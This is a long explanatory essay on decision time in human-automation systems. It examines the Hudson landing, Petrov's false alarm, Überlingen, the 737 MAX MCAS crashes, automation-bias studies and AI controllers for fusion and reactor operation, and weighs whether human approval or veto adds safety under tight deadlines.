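The captain seems to have made his decisions much as Klein describes. He considered LaGuardia, then Teterboro, then the river, and dropped each airport when he judged that he couldn't reach it. He never compared the three, at least not aloud. Late in the descent he asked Skiles for ideas, and Skiles had none.

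Sullenberger had never landed an airliner on water, but he had 19,663 flight hours, 4,765 of them in this type of aircraft. On every landing, a pilot judges whether the aircraft will reach the runway and finds out within minutes whether he was right. Both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions hold for that judgement. Skiles had almost as many total hours but only 37 in an A320, which he had qualified to fly 15 days earlier.

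The investigators had pilots test in a simulator whether the plane could have reached an airport. In 15 usable runs the pilot turned towards an airport immediately, and 8 of these ended in a successful landing. But these pilots knew in advance what would happen and where they would turn. In one further run, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back to LaGuardia, to allow for the time needed to understand the situation and decide what to do, and did not reach the runway.

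One delayed run is weak evidence, but its 35-second delay was shorter than the 54 seconds that passed before the captain rejected the runway at LaGuardia. Even with no delay, 7 of the 15 attempts failed. A failed attempt would have ended in a densely built city. Landing on the river was a sound choice, even though an immediate turn might have worked.

### The officer who did not believe the satellites

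Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty at a missile-warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. The computers signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the warning was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

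In interviews years later he gave several reasons. An American first strike would have involved hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was new, and he did not trust it. Ground radar had picked up nothing, though it could not yet have seen missiles at that distance. He also spoke of a gut feeling and said he had been far from certain.

An example with invented numbers shows why Petrov's first reason was a strong one. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, and the satellites raise a false alarm one night in 1,000. An alarm then means a real attack about 1 time in 100. If only one attack in 20 would begin with so few missiles, but every false alarm looks like this one, the chance that the attack is real drops to about 1 in 2,000. An analyst could have worked this out beforehand and put it in the instructions, so a written rule could have covered Petrov's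 judgement even though the rules he had did not.

By Kahneman and Klein's standard, he had no skilled intuition about nuclear attacks, because nobody has practised recognising one. But he knew the warning system and its weaknesses, and he seems to have used that knowledge.

A retired Soviet general made the false alarm public in the 1990s, but almost everything we know about what Petrov thought that night, and how close he came to reporting an attack, comes from Petrov himself. If he had confirmed the warning, the result might have been a war or only a brief alarm in Moscow. His superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, and in 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that such a decision could not have rested on a single warning system.

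### Cases that nobody tells stories about

An officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would also have been right that night, so we can't tell from one success whether an officer used good judgement or had a habit that happened to be right. Kahneman and Klein warn that when people's guesses happen to turn out well, both they and those watching tend to credit their skill.

Luck also played a part on the Hudson. *Survival on the Hudson (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2010) reports that the NTSB shared the public's impression that "fortuitous" circumstances had helped everyone to survive. The same decision at night could have ended with many deaths, and far fewer people would then cite it as an example of judgement.

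Suppose 100 crews depart from their written rules in an emergency, and this helps in 60 cases and does harm in 40. If half the successes become well known but only a tenth of the failures do, the public hears about 30 successes and 4 failures. Departing from the rules then seems to work 88 percent of the time, when the true figure is 60 percent.

The record can also be biased against human judgement, because a failure that kills people gets a long investigation, while a crew that skips a bad step may not mention it. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, one of the most technologically advanced ships in the US Navy, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake and killed all 290 people aboard. The disaster led the Navy to fund research on decisions under stress and helped bring together the researchers who share Klein's approach.

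Their own studies have a related weakness. They usually choose experts by asking colleagues who is good at the job, or by looking at records of successful outcomes. This is a reasonable way to learn how good commanders think, but it leaves out commanders who thought the same way and got it wrong.

The simulator study by Roth and colleagues is therefore better evidence than any of the famous cases. Every crew in a scenario faced much the same fault, and the researchers reported the crew that never found the leak as well as the one that did. To measure what judgement adds, they would have needed a second set of crews told to follow the written procedures exactly.

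## What goes wrong when people and fast automation share a decision?

Designers who automate a process usually keep an operator on hand to take over when the automation fails or something happens that they didn't plan for. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate every task they can specify and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the others. These include the rare and difficult cases, which the operator is less prepared for because the machine now handles the ordinary ones.

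### What automation leaves to the operator

One problem is that operators lose practice. An experienced operator moves a plant smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge pointed out that such skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may handle the plant like a beginner. The expert also has to take over when something is already wrong and the plant needs unusual actions.

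As automation becomes more reliable, people get less experience of taking over from it. Suppose an autopilot hands control back unexpectedly once in 20,000 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year will experience this about once in 25 years. If engineers make the autopilot ten times as reliable, most pilots will never experience it, and those who do will be handling it for the first time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

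The operator also lacks a current picture of the process, and has no time to build one if he has to take over within seconds. Someone who controls a plant by hand knows what he has just done and what he expects to happen next. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture.

Asking the operator to watch the automation closely doesn't solve the problem. Even a motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. And if the computer decides faster than a person can, using more information, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, a task Bainbridge called impossible.

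In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process.

Bainbridge's paper bases its argument on other people's studies, not all of which favour less automation. In one study, computer help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. In another, people did better by hand when they had a single quantity to control, but better with an autopilot in a busy simulated cockpit.

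### Thirty-six seconds over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 airliner were crossing southern Germany at 36,000 feet on paths that met at a right angle. Both had TCAS, the collision avoidance system described earlier, which coordinates its commands so that one crew climbs and the other descends. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. The times below come from the German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004).

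| Universal time (p.m.) | Before the collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9:34:42 | 50 s | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 9:34:49 | 43 s | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 9:34:56 | 36 s | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb; the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down |
| 9:34:58 | 34 s | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and starts to descend |
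| 9:34:59 | 33 s | The Tupolev's copilot points out the command to climb; the instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 9:35:03 | 29 s | The controller repeats his instruction, and the instructor acknowledges it |
| 9:35:10 | 22 s | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 9:35:19 | 13 s | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent; the controller doesn't hear it |
| 9:35:24 | 8 s | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster; the copilot points this out too |
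| 9:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. The controller's instruction would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not directed the Boeing to descend as well. The controller could not see the TCAS commands, and TCAS did not take his instruction into account.

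The controller lacked the current picture that Bainbridge described, although automation was not the main reason. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. The controller was working at two screens, guiding a delayed Airbus to another airport and trying to call that airport on a faulty phone system. Maintenance work had also disabled the visual warning he would have received about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe got a warning 128 seconds before the collision and tried eleven times to phone him but could not get through.

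The Tupolev's crew fits the argument less well. They had been discussing the other aircraft for over a minute, and the commander had seen it. They did lack practice with TCAS, having taken a course on it but never trained with it in a simulator. But the BFU found a more basic problem in the written rules. One passage of the crew's manual prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS command, while another called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions. International rules left room for the pilot's judgement. The investigators believed the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

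### Changing the rule and the software

In October 2002 the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow a TCAS command whatever the controller told them, unless doing so was too dangerous. Under International Civil Aviation Organization procedures, the command now takes priority over a conflicting instruction from the controller, and the controller should stop directing an aircraft once its crew reports a TCAS manoeuvre. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after the command, so the BFU also wanted aircraft to transmit these commands to controllers automatically.

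The software also needed to change. TCAS could already reverse a command if one crew did the opposite of what it had been told, but only if at least nine seconds had passed since the first command, at least four seconds remained before the collision, and the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending almost level with each other, so TCAS never issued a reversal. The designers had made the conditions strict because frequent reversals would have damaged pilots' trust.

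Engineers had developed a modification to the TCAS logic before the Überlingen accident. In a simulation of the encounter, it produced a reversal that would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) says a later form of this change was proposed in 2004. EUROCONTROL's guide for pilots, *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), gives 1 December 2015 as the deadline for upgrading existing aircraft in Europe, more than 13 years after the collision. The guide also lists the old logic as a contributory factor in a 2001 accident near Yaizu, Japan.

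### A machine that kept acting on one bad sensor

TCAS gave the pilots instructions, but MCAS, a software function in the Boeing 737 MAX, moved the controls itself. Boeing added it to make the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s when its nose was high. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the measured angle was too large while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

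One MCAS command could tilt the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds. A pilot could stop and undo it with electric switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a large angle five seconds after he released them, MCAS started again. If he undid only half of each command, the stabiliser would be 3.75 degrees out of place after three commands. To stop MCAS for good, the crew had to cut power to the stabiliser motor with two other switches.

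On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. According to the final report by Indonesia's accident investigators, the captain repeatedly countered the automatic nose-down commands before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The day before, a different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft. That crew, which had a third pilot in the cockpit, cut power to the motor that was pushing the nose down and reached its destination.

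Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted stabiliser movement within about four seconds. In September 2019 the NTSB reported that the company had tested unwanted MCAS commands in a simulator without reproducing the sensor failure that would cause them. The real failure also shook the control column to warn of a stall and set off alerts about conflicting speed and altitude readings. The crew therefore had several apparent emergencies to sort out, and their manual did not describe MCAS. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator.

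After the first accident, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots to use the cut-off switches, but Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 still crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The preliminary report by Ethiopia's investigators shows that the crew used the switches about 35 seconds after the first MCAS command, when the aircraft was already badly out of balance. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the first officer reported that turning the stabiliser by hand wasn't working. The flight data suggest that the crew later restored electric power to the stabiliser. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the recording ended less than half a minute later.

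These accidents support Bainbridge's claim that designers leave people the hard cases, though the pilots' skills need not have faded for this to cause trouble. The safety analysis relied on the pilots to do a job within a set time, but nobody had realistically tested whether they could. The revised software, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. They must also train for it in a simulator.

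### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People either overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning, or follow a wrong recommendation although other evidence contradicts it. Researchers can't tell from accidents how often people accept a machine's mistakes, but they can measure this in experiments that supply both right and wrong advice.

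In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how people respond when an automated aid makes mistakes. Eighty students worked on a simulated flying task, half of them with a monitoring aid that was usually right. Their gauges were always correct, and the experimenters had told them so. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time.

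Students with a new task might trust an aid more than professionals would. Dratsch and colleagues therefore tested 27 radiologists on 50 breast X-rays (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). Each X-ray came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from an artificial intelligence program. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
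|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience therefore helped a good deal, but even the experts were wrong on more than half of the images with a misleading suggestion. That figure is rough because there were only five experts. The drop in accuracy may also overstate the effect of the suggestions if the images with misleading suggestions were harder to read.

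A comparison with people who receive no advice avoids this difficulty. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) pooled such comparisons in *Automation Bias*, a review centred on medical decision aids. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. If doctors without advice made 20 mistakes in 100 cases, wrong advice on all 100 would raise that to about 25. This effect is much smaller than the one in the student experiment, so we can't assume that people simply follow the advice they see on a screen.

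Pilots often make the opposite error and fail to follow TCAS. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, examined radar records from nine million flight hours and classified only 38 percent of its commands as followed. In most of the other cases, pilots ignored the command or flew the opposite manoeuvre. The same people may trust an aid too much on one task and too little on another, so a general instruction to be more sceptical could reduce one error and increase the other.

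### Taking back the wheel

Automated cars pose Bainbridge's problem for drivers, who have far less training than pilots. The car drives itself under certain conditions and signals the driver to take over when it reaches the limits of those conditions. Researchers measure takeover time from this signal to the driver's first steering or braking action.

In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car. The average of the studies' mean times was about 2.7 seconds, but the means ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet and were quicker when the situation was urgent. Most of the studies took place in simulators, where drivers, like the reactor crews, expect something to happen.

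Drivers also vary widely in how long they take to resume control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers take over when they felt ready, with no emergency ahead. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car travels 63 metres in 1.9 seconds and 857 metres in 25.7 seconds. Some of the slow drivers could doubtless have hurried, but a driver who takes over sooner may not yet know what is around the car.

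Drivers still need time to steady their steering after they take the wheel back. *Transition to Manual* (Merat et al., 2014) found that this took about 35 to 40 seconds after the automation handed back control. During that time, the driver has legal and physical control of the car but steers it worse than someone who has been driving all along. Drivers asked to take over ten seconds before an obstacle could do so promptly in nearly every test and still be unprepared to choose between braking and changing lanes.

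### When approval is only a formality

Some systems avoid a handover by keeping the machine in charge of the details and asking a person to approve each action. This works if the person can tell good recommendations from bad ones in the time available. If they can't, the approval step delays the action without reliably catching bad recommendations.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer with two minutes and a separate set of instruments might reject 15 of the wrong ones and 10 of the 980 right ones. With five seconds and only the system's own screen, he has no evidence to distinguish the two groups. If he rejects 5 percent of all recommendations on a hunch, he stops, on average, one wrong action and 49 right ones. If he approves everything, all 20 wrong actions go ahead. Either way, every decision is recorded as reviewed by a person.

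Explanations on the screen help only if the reviewer has time to check them against another source. A program that misreads a sensor can give a clear explanation based on the false reading. The reactor crew in the earlier example needed two minutes to read and check advice, so they would have to guess if given only ten seconds to approve an action.

Human approval can still be useful when the deadline is short. Petrov had only minutes, but he could draw on knowledge that didn't come from the system he was judging. An approver also needs to be able to refuse. If nobody has prepared an alternative, refusing means doing nothing while the emergency continues, so the pressure to approve is strong even when the evidence is weak.

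### Letting the person stop an action

Under consent, the machine waits for a person to approve an action, whereas with a veto, it acts unless the person stops it. The results differ only when the person doesn't respond in time.

Suppose one alert in ten is a real emergency, and the person responds in time, and correctly, to 60 percent of alerts. In 100 alerts, a system that requires consent fails to act in 4 of the 10 real emergencies. A system that acts unless vetoed acts in all 10 but takes 36 needless actions in the 90 false alarms. The veto is better if a missed emergency does more than nine times as much harm as a needless action. A collision is far more than nine times as bad as an unnecessary climb, so the veto is better for avoiding collisions. For launching a missile, a needless action would be catastrophic, so requiring consent is safer even if it is slow.

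The F-16's ground-avoidance system, which has saved unconscious pilots, is the best evidence for acting without consent. Airliners have moved some way in this direction. *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability* describes an Airbus function that automatically flies TCAS commands when the autopilot is on. All A350s and A380s have it, and about a third of A330s and of the A320 family did in September 2021. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European research partnership, found that automatic responses made TCAS considerably safer as long as they began within four seconds, whatever share of pilots complied with its commands. This result comes from computer simulations of encounters, not from a count of collisions avoided in service.

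IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, accepted automatic collision avoidance systems on certain conditions. Its 2014 position paper, *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, asked for a warning before any automatic change of path and a way to disengage the autopilot before or during the manoeuvre. It also asked for the system to be inhibited below 1,500 feet, to avoid nuisance activations around take-off and landing.

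A veto over automation works only if it lasts and the person knows what to stop. MCAS technically allowed a veto, since the pilot could counter each command with the switches on the control wheel. But MCAS could act again five seconds later, and the Lion Air captain had to keep countering it until he handed over control. The cut-off switches could stop it lastingly, but a crew first had to work out that the stabiliser was the problem.

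### Deciding beforehand who has authority

Under the rule adopted after Überlingen, the crew obeys a TCAS command even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction. Because authority is settled before the flight, nobody has to weigh the two in the remaining 30 seconds or approve a command that they couldn't properly assess. Lathrop's agreed threshold for evacuations would have worked the same way.

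The record since then shows that a rule by itself may change little. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder issued by controllers and pilots, cites the European radar study's finding that crews manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34 percent of cases, counting all kinds of command, including those to level off. For plain orders to climb or descend, FlightGlobal reports that opposite reactions reached 22 percent and correct compliance never exceeded 30 percent, even when the command lasted longer.

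Some of these failures are only slow or weak responses. Pilots were following markedly more of the commands correctly when the researchers checked 12 seconds after each command, though almost a third were still not flown correctly. Many of the aircraft would have missed each other anyway, and EUROCONTROL acknowledged that its study couldn't directly determine how much safety had suffered. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, also found that every day some aircraft flew with TCAS out of service or set to give warnings without commands.

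Pilots themselves report fewer lapses. In a survey of 3,800 pilots, summarised in *TCAS RA Not Followed*, they said they had disregarded 15 percent of commands and done the opposite in 6 percent. The main reason, given in 45 percent of the cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. Pilots may not remember climbing too gently as a failure to comply, but it would count as one in the radar study.

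Authority agreed beforehand also depends on a reliable trigger. In effect, Boeing had given MCAS authority to push the nose down whenever the angle of attack was too large, but the system relied on a single sensor's reading of that angle. TCAS's authority is better justified because the two aircraft exchange information and coordinate their commands. Even so, a pilot may disregard a command if following it would endanger the aircraft. ACAS X chooses commands better, but pilots still need that exception.

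### Practising without the automation

Practice is the remedy that follows most directly from Bainbridge's argument. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. Simple simulators can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, so she wanted training to include general problem-solving strategies as well as fixed responses.

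An experiment with airline pilots suggests which skills most need practice. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly still good, even though many seldom practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the navigation display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. A few minutes of flying by hand on a clear day would mainly exercise the skills that had lasted best, rather than the mental tasks that automation normally handles.

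For TCAS, the survey of 3,800 pilots links regular simulator sessions, with realistic scenarios and no advance warning, to a lower chance of ignoring a command. Pilots who train more may differ in other ways, so the sessions may not be the cause. But there is room for more training. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that pilots trained for the less common commands, such as crossing the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30 percent of the time. About 5 percent of those who had failed to follow a command reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

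## Does present-day AI remove the delay?

The programs described so far mostly follow rules that people wrote or look up answers in tables calculated beforehand. Two newer kinds of program learn from examples, and they affect the time budget differently. A trained controller turns measurements directly into commands for the equipment, so it can act without waiting for an operator. A language model takes in text and produces text, such as a recommendation, which usually gives the operator more to read.

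### Learning to control a plasma

Some of the fastest trained controllers are used in fusion experiments. A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic coils to keep plasma away from its walls. Plasma is a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. It can shift within thousandths of a second, so a computer has to adjust the coils constantly.

Degrave and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network to control the plasma in a tokamak. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually changes its behaviour to score higher. The network practised in a simulator, where losing the plasma does no damage. The researchers then connected the network to a real tokamak in Lausanne, where it set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

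Each command had to be ready within a tenth of a millisecond. The network could meet this limit because most of the computing happened during training, as with the precomputed policy of ACAS X. In use, the network carried out a fixed number of multiplications, which took the same time whatever the plasma was doing.

*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo et al., 2024) describes a system that had slightly more time to act. At the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, one network estimated, up to 300 milliseconds ahead, the risk of an instability that disrupts the magnetic field holding the plasma. A trained controller adjusted the heating and the plasma's shape to keep that risk low. A controller running at the Lausanne rate could send 3,000 commands in 300 milliseconds, which is about how long a person needs just to react to a light.

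In both systems, the network's output controls the equipment directly instead of advising a person. This removes the time needed to read and check the output, but also the person's chance to catch a mistake. Researchers running an experiment can usually accept that, because if the controller fails, they lose the plasma and can normally try again. It is harder to accept in a fission reactor, which still has to get rid of its decay heat after a bad command.

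### A reactor command in milliseconds

Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a controller for a pressurised water reactor. They started from a small language model, with 360 million adjustable numbers, and taught it to write rod commands instead of sentences. Each test went like this:

1. The model received the reactor's present power and the power wanted.
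2. It wrote six numbers, giving a position, a time and a speed for each of two groups of control rods.
3. KOMODO, a simulator of reactor physics, carried out the command and calculated the final power.
4. The researchers compared the final power with the target.

They trained three versions on different numbers of simulated examples and tested each version 2,000 times.

| Training examples | Within 1% of target | Within 5% | Within 10% |
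|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |

The best version had a mean error of 0.61 percent and produced a command in milliseconds, so the computing time was close to zero.

The researchers' main criterion for success was ending within 5 percent of the target power, which is generous for small changes. If the target is 96 percent of the present power, a controller that does not move the rods ends up about 4 percent off and still succeeds. The 1 percent column is therefore more informative.

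The best version met the 5 percent criterion in every test that called for a power change of 10 percent or more, but in only 86 percent of the tests that called for a smaller one. All 52 failures came from the 75 commands that moved both groups of rods at the same time. A filter that refused these commands would have prevented every failure in this test, but it would have left all 75 requests unanswered.

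The size of the worst errors is unclear. Lee and colleagues put the largest error at under 2 percent in one passage, but elsewhere they report that 1 percent of the errors were above 7.22 percent. The figure of under 2 percent can't be right, because 2.6 percent of the tests missed the target by more than 5 percent.

The model also worked without feedback. It gave one command and received no readings while the rods moved, because the simulator outputs the plant's state only at the end of a run. If the real rods had 10 percent less effect than the simulated ones, a command meant to lower the power from 100 to 60 percent would leave it at 64 percent. The plasma controllers would measure this error and correct it with their next commands, which a controller that acts only once can't do.

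Lee and colleagues compared their model with two simpler controllers that also had to act only once. One moved the rods in fixed proportion to the power change and succeeded in 40.7 percent of tests. The other used six proportions, depending on the size and direction of the change, and succeeded in 75.8 percent. The researchers acknowledge that neither represents the best modern control engineering, and they leave a comparison with that for later work.

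Every test began with a healthy plant, correct instruments and the rods in the same position, so the results provide little evidence about emergencies. The researchers describe the model as a possible component in a system with other safeguards, not as a safety system by itself.

They also suggest that operators could have the model propose dozens of commands, try them in a simulator and choose the best. This would turn the controller back into an adviser. They estimate that generating and screening the proposals would take minutes, so the model's ability to produce each one in milliseconds would make little difference.

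### Fast forecasts of slow accidents

Detailed accident simulations can be too slow to show an operator what an action would do, which is the use McCarthy had in mind. A surrogate model is a neural network that learns to imitate such a simulation and produces similar results much faster.

Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, built a surrogate model for a South Korean reactor design, the OPR1000. They trained it on simulations of one type of accident, in which the plant loses the water that cools its pumps and other equipment. The full set had 11,000 simulated accidents, each lasting 72 hours, and they kept 1,100 for testing.

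In its main version, the surrogate starts with ten sets of readings taken 15 minutes apart. It predicts ten quantities, such as pressure and water level, 15 minutes ahead. It then adds this prediction to the readings, drops the oldest set and predicts the next step. After 279 steps, the forecast reaches the end of the 72 hours.

The researchers scored each forecast with *R*², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that does no better than predicting each quantity's average value throughout. The median score was 0.947, but 3.8 percent of forecasts scored below zero. Errors also accumulated because each prediction builds on earlier ones. In one of the trained models, the typical error grew from 0.2 percent of a quantity's range at the first step to about 8 percent at the last.

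A crew would have to wait two and a quarter hours for the ten sets of readings. By then, the water at Three Mile Island was already below the top of the core. A version that needed only three sets, five minutes apart, could start after ten minutes, but its average error was nearly three times as large.

The surrogate also received information that no crew would have. The researchers gave it the times, taken from the original simulation, at which pumps would start or fail and operators would take emergency measures. When they held these inputs at their starting values in a test of an earlier version, its median score fell to −4.68. A crew could enter its own planned actions and ask what would happen if nothing else broke. But some equipment starts automatically when a pressure or temperature crosses a limit, so the crew would also have to enter the time when that would happen, which is part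 of what it wants to find out.

Jeong and colleagues devised a program to detect unreliable forecasts. It measures how far a forecast strays from the conditions in the training examples, accepts it if the distance is small and otherwise calls for the full simulation. It accepted about 37 percent of forecasts, and none of those scored below zero. But about 9 percent of the accepted forecasts were seriously wrong about the temperature at the core's exit. They missed its peak by more than 100 degrees Celsius, misjudged the time it passed a danger level by more than an hour, or wrongly predicted that it would pass that level. The other 63 percent of forecasts would still need the slow simulation, so the delay would remain in those cases.

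The researchers didn't measure how much time the surrogate saves, and they say it is not a tool for real-time decisions. They recommend it for sorting through large numbers of possible accidents in advance. Such sorting could still help in an emergency if it leads to better procedures.

### How long a language model's advice takes

Unlike the expert systems of the 1980s, a language model can respond to a situation that nobody wrote a rule for. But its answer may be fluent but wrong, so a crew has at least as much reason to check it.

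The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many current models first write a long passage of reasoning, which improves their answers to difficult questions but takes time. The length of this passage varies, as does the length of a chain of rules in an expert system. A programmer can limit it, but the model may then have to answer before its reasoning is complete.

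The table below adds up the time for one recommendation. It assumes that the model takes one second to start, then writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 150-token recommendation at 100 tokens a second, a plausible speed for a commercial service. The crew reads for 30 seconds, as in the earlier example, and then checks three instrument readings on its own screens. Each check is assumed to take 37 seconds, the time that Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculated in *AutoGraph* for finding and confirming one value in a digital control room.

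| | With reasoning | Ten times faster | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Reasoning | 30 s | 3 s | 0 |
| Writing the recommendation | 1.5 s | 0.2 s | 1.5 s |
| Reading it | 30 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Checking three values | 111 s | 111 s | 111 s |
| **Total** | **174 s** | **145 s** | **144 s** |

In the earlier example, advice shortened the crew's own diagnosis by 180 seconds. With these numbers, the reasoning model saves the crew a net 6 seconds. If it were ten times faster, it would save 35 seconds. Reading and checking the advice takes 141 seconds, so the saving could not exceed 39 seconds however fast the model was.

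Leaving out the reasoning saves almost as much time, but the answers may be worse. Under the earlier accuracy condition, the reasoning model has to be right at least 96 percent of the time to save any time on average, and the model without reasoning at least 80 percent. So the model without reasoning is the better choice if it is nearly as accurate, but not if it fails on the unusual faults for which the crew most needs help.

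Many tests of language models hide this trade-off because the problem does not change while the model works on it. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) describes tests using games that continue while the model reasons. Models that answered quickly planned poorly, and models that reasoned at length often acted too late. Combining a quick process with a slower one, as in Guardian, worked better than using either alone as the games became harder and faster.

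These games let the model act directly, so they leave out the time a person would need. They also have fixed rules and clear scores. They support the claim that time pressure makes language models perform worse, but they can't show how often a model would be right about a failing reactor.

### Finding a reading on the screen

Since checking takes up most of the total time, a program that shortened the checks could help more than a faster language model. In a digital control room, an operator may have to click through several screens to reach one value, so a single line in a procedure can involve many actions. AutoGraph is designed to find readings automatically.

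The researchers recorded where people clicked on a simulator of the HTR-PM, a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. They used these records to build, by hand, a map of which button leads to which display. When a procedure requires a value, the program finds it on the map, works out the route and makes the clicks itself. In one example, it opens the flowcharts, then the nuclear island system, then a display where it reads a pressure that should be 13.86 megapascals.

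Xiao and colleagues compared the program with six graduate students, who were offered a reward for finishing first. The program was faster in every task. The students also made two errors on the check for which the researchers later calculated the 37 seconds. The researchers put the chance of an error in that check at 0.82 percent, which implies about a 2.4 percent chance of at least one error in three similar checks.

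If AutoGraph cut each check from 37 seconds to 10, the reasoning model's total in the table would fall from 174 seconds to about 93, and the crew would save 87 seconds instead of 6. A model ten times as fast would give a much smaller gain.

But the check becomes less independent. If the language model and AutoGraph both rely on a broken sensor, they will agree, and the crew will get its false confirmation sooner. A useful check needs a reading from a different instrument. Somebody also has to decide which value to look up. AutoGraph can find any value on its map, but the students' tasks specified exactly what to look for, so the experiment didn't test this harder step.

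### A program that asks for approval

Many of the same researchers have since built a larger assistant around this idea. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, describe a program that tries to judge how reliable the operator is likely to be, as well as what the plant is doing:

1. A neural network identifies the event from the plant's readings.
2. AutoGraph turns the written procedure into a route through the screens.
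3. A simulation of human thinking estimates how long the operator will take and where he may get confused.
4. A language model helps estimate the chance of human error in the present conditions.
5. A final stage combines these estimates and compares the risk with a limit. If the risk is low, the program may help with minor navigation. If it is high, the program may only suggest actions, and a person has to approve them.

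The language model's step can take up to 150 seconds. If a crew had to wait for it before seeing a recommendation, then spent 30 seconds reading the recommendation and 111 seconds checking it, the total could reach 291 seconds, nearly two minutes longer than the diagnosis time the advice was meant to save. The program could estimate some risks before an emergency, but not the effect of conditions that arise during it.

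Under the approval rule, the program restricts itself most when it classifies the operator as overloaded, which is also when he has the least time to read a suggestion and an explanation of its risk. Xiao and colleagues want future versions to respond within microseconds. That would help with automatic actions, but a recommendation that needs approval would still wait for the operator.

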